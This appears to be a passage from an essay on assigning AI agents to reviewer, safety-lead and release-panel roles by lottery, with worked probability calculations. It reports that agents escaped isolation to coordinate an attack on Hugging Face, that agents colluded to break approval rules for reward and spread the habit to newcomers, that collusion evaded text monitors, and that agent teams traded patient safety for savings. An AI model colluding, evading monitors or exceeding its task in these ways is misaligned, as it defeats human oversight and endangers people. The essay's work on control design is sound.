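Nobody has measured $\rho$ for misalignment, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters that would carry the same information:

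$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

On 51 of the 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one question. The majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single model, while independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap most among accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying design.

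Shared mistakes on test questions are a reason to draw committees from several developers' models, but they don't show how much safer that would make the committees. Two models can misread the same sentence without sharing a hidden aim, and two copies of one model may behave differently if given different instructions or material.

### When most agents join in

The committee formula also assumes that the misaligned share of the pool is fixed before the draw, and a committee protects against misaligned agents only if they are a minority. An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on both assumptions. Agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI.

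According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model.

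A committee of nine drawn from the 1,200 would have had a majority of attackers about 70 per cent of the time, and a committee drawn from the 533 almost always would have.

The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in the test, however, so a draw from all of them would mostly have picked agents that took no part. But METR studied only agents that used the board, and others might have joined if they had found it. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. An agent that would have reviewed honestly before using the board might not have done so after a few hours on it.

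These figures are approximate, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and some of the 533 may have taken part only briefly. They still suggest that an operator who uses a lottery must also control how the agents communicate, much as a court sequesters a jury.

### Moving agents between groups

Participants collude when they cooperate, secretly or tacitly, against the purpose of their system. Abbink's bribery experiments showed that collusion is easier between partners who meet repeatedly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) therefore proposes shuffling agents at random between groups and regularly adding newcomers that have not learned to collude. It also suggests rotating the agents that oversee others, auditing at random and mixing different models.

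They take these ideas from human institutions and do not test them on AI agents. They also point out three difficulties. Developers can copy or reset an agent very easily, so it is unclear when a replacement is a different agent. It is often hard to tell which agent caused a joint outcome. Shuffling agents breaks up useful cooperation as well as collusion.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) has since tested what happens when one of two colluding agents is replaced. The two agents checked each other's work on short programs. A rule allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the log was too long to send, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. The agents earned points for judging the work correctly. Because most of the work was sound, they earned more by breaking the rule and approving it. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding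 when both agents approved.

Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono erased one agent's memory, so that a newcomer in effect took its place.

| Result | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped: old agent's approvals | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stopped: newcomer's approvals | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continued: pairs colluding again within five rounds | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
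| Reward continued: same, with two newcomers | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, the newcomer's refusals prevented collusion, but the old agent kept approving. With the reward, the newcomer soon learned to approve as well, and in two of the three models, an old agent and a newcomer came to collude more often than two newcomers did. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

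Erasing both agents' memories after the reward had stopped ended the collusion completely, but erasing only part of their memories usually did not. Cahyono also tried removing the cause by letting the agents send complete logs, after which agents that had been colluding accepted deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases.

These results come from pairs of agents that could not do useful work without breaking a rule, so they may not apply to larger groups or to agents with a hidden aim. But they suggest that an operator who shuffles agents should also clear their memories and look for whatever rewarded the collusion. Otherwise, shuffling could move agents with bad habits into groups that had none.

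Shuffling has another drawback, which simple arithmetic shows. Suppose four of a team's 20 agents are misaligned, and one agent reviews each piece of work. A misaligned author has a 3 in 19 chance, or about 16 per cent, of getting a misaligned reviewer. If the pairs are fixed, the author has that reviewer for all ten of its tasks or for none. If the reviewer changes each time, the average number of tasks with a misaligned reviewer stays the same, but the chance of at least one is

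$$1-\left(\tfrac{16}{19}\right)^{10}\approx 82\%$$

Shuffling therefore suits work where the danger is a long series of small abuses, which an honest reviewer will probably notice and report. Requiring two reviewers is better where a single bad approval could do lasting harm. The chance that both are misaligned is about 1.8 per cent on each task, and 16 per cent on at least one of the ten.

Mixing models has some experimental support, but it comes from simulated markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had competing agents set prices. Two agents told to care about long-term profit charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price, three charged 36 per cent more, and five charged only 3 per cent more. Replacing one of two agents with a simpler learning algorithm cut the difference to 8 per cent or less, whereas pairing a large and a small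 version of the same model barely changed it. If the same is true of reviewers, a team gains little by mixing sizes of one developer's model.

An operator who looks for collusion only in what agents write may miss most of it. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. For 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair did better relative to the other agents with the channel than without it. But the model that scored the conversations rated them clearly more collusive for only two of the models tested. The 11 include any gain, however small, so some may be due to chance.

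Monitoring each action separately may not be enough either. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *ORBIT* that checks which greatly reduced the success of a lone compromised agent in a coding task gave no measurable protection against colluding agents. But if a program assigns reviewers at random, investigators can look for agents that approve one author's work unusually often, much as researchers looked for suspicious pairings in Madagascar's customs data.

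### One agent in charge of safety

Lotteries and rotation spread power among agents, but spreading responsibility can make a team less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose between safety and savings.

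Teams tended to choose savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

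The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix the dangers to patients that they found. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

The most helpful measures were making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Together, they brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. Having agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help.

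This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect a team with large committees. The committee formula counts votes and assumes that honest members do their job. Nine honest agents could still approve a dangerous change if each expects another to check it. However, Srinivasan and colleagues studied only cooperative agents, all running on Claude models, and a misaligned agent would benefit greatly from a role that let it change any file.

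Drawing the safety lead by lot is one way to reconcile the two. The eight programmers in each team were copies of the same model, so the manager's choice probably made little difference, and a lottery might have worked just as well. The operator could draw the lead at the start of a project and keep the same one until the end, so that every agent knows who is responsible. The operator could also limit the damage a misaligned lead could do by not letting it release the finished software. Nobody has tested whether a lead with less authority would be as effective.

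### Roles that need skill or continuity

A plain lottery works best for short tasks that any agent in the pool can do, such as reviewing one small change. It is riskier when models differ in skill. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) randomly assigned models to roles in debates meant to produce better answers to test questions. The team did better or worse than one model playing every role, depending on the draw.

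To choose a safety lead or a reviewer of security code, the operator can test the agents and draw lots among those that pass, much as Basel drew from a shortlist of finalists. But whoever sets the test controls the pool, as the Medici did in Florence. Humans should therefore set and mark the test, and no agent that might benefit should take part in either.

Even a fairly run test can make the pool worse. Suppose four of 20 agents are misaligned, and eight of the 20 pass the test. If misaligned agents are as likely as others to pass, an agent drawn from those eight has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. If all four pass because they run on the most capable model, the chance is 50 per cent. A test of accuracy may also favour models that share blind spots, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

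An agent that takes over the planning of a long project halfway through has to learn why its predecessor made each decision. The operator can therefore choose a planner on merit and leave it in place, as Athens did with its generals, but should give it no say over who reviews its work. By contrast, no agent needs to hold credentials permanently, because a program can keep them and use them only when the right agents have approved an action.

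### A worked assignment

Suppose a company has 20 agents writing software for a month. It could fill the roles as follows.

| Role | How the company fills it | Term | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | People choose the most capable agent | Whole project | Cannot approve work or choose reviewers |
| Safety lead | A draw from eight agents that passed a test | Whole project | Can stop work and fix problems, but not release software |
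| Two reviewers for each change | A draw after the author submits the change, with each reviewer on a different model from the author and from the other | One change | Both must approve |
| Release panel of five | A draw when the software is ready, with at most two agents on any one model | One decision | Four votes needed, otherwise people decide |
| Holder of credentials | A trusted program | Permanent | Acts only when the panel has approved a release |
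| Auditors | People check a random tenth of approved changes | Whole project | – |

The trusted program also makes the draws. For each one, it records which agents are eligible, generates a fresh random number, logs the result and gives the selected agents access. Reviewers and panel members start with no memory of earlier reviews. They read the safety requirements, and each panel member tests and reports on one assigned part.

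Eighteen agents remain after the company has chosen a planner and a safety lead. Ten run on one model, four on a second and four on a third. Assume that the planner and the lead are honest, and that four of the 18 are misaligned for reasons unrelated to their model.

If each of the 18 writes five changes, misaligned agents write 20 of the 90. For each of those 20, three misaligned agents remain among the 17 possible reviewers, so the chance that both reviewers are misaligned is

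$$\frac{3}{17}\times\frac{2}{16}\approx 2.2\%$$

On average, this will happen to about 0.4 of the 20 changes. If each change had only one reviewer, about 3.5 would get a misaligned one.

To force a release, all four misaligned agents would have to be on the panel:

$$\frac{\binom{4}{4}\binom{14}{1}}{\binom{18}{5}}=\frac{14}{8568}\approx 0.16\%$$

The drawback is that any two members can block a release, and about 30 per cent of panels will include at least two misaligned agents. If three votes were enough, misaligned agents could force or block a release on 4.4 per cent of panels. The company accepts more blocked releases because people can review a blocked release but may be unable to undo a harmful one.

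The limit of two seats per model protects against a fault shared by every copy of a model. Venice similarly allowed each family only one seat on a committee. If all ten agents on the most common model were misaligned, an unrestricted draw would give them at least four of the five seats 22.5 per cent of the time. With the limit, they could never force a release alone. If a second model were also misaligned, agents on the two models could sometimes force a release together, and Kohli gives some reason to worry that models from different developers fail together.

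The figures also assume that the agents cannot alter the program or communicate outside the channels that the company monitors, and a draw cannot ensure either condition. If the agents could spread a shared aim, as happened on the message board that METR investigated, more than four of the 18 might become misaligned. If 11 were misaligned, spread evenly across the models, they would have enough votes to force a release about 32 per cent of the time.

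Honest reviewers must also notice harmful changes, and the calculation doesn't cover how often they will. The audits are a check on this. If careless reviewers approved ten harmful changes along with the other 80, a random audit of nine of the 90 would have about a two in three chance of including at least one of the ten.
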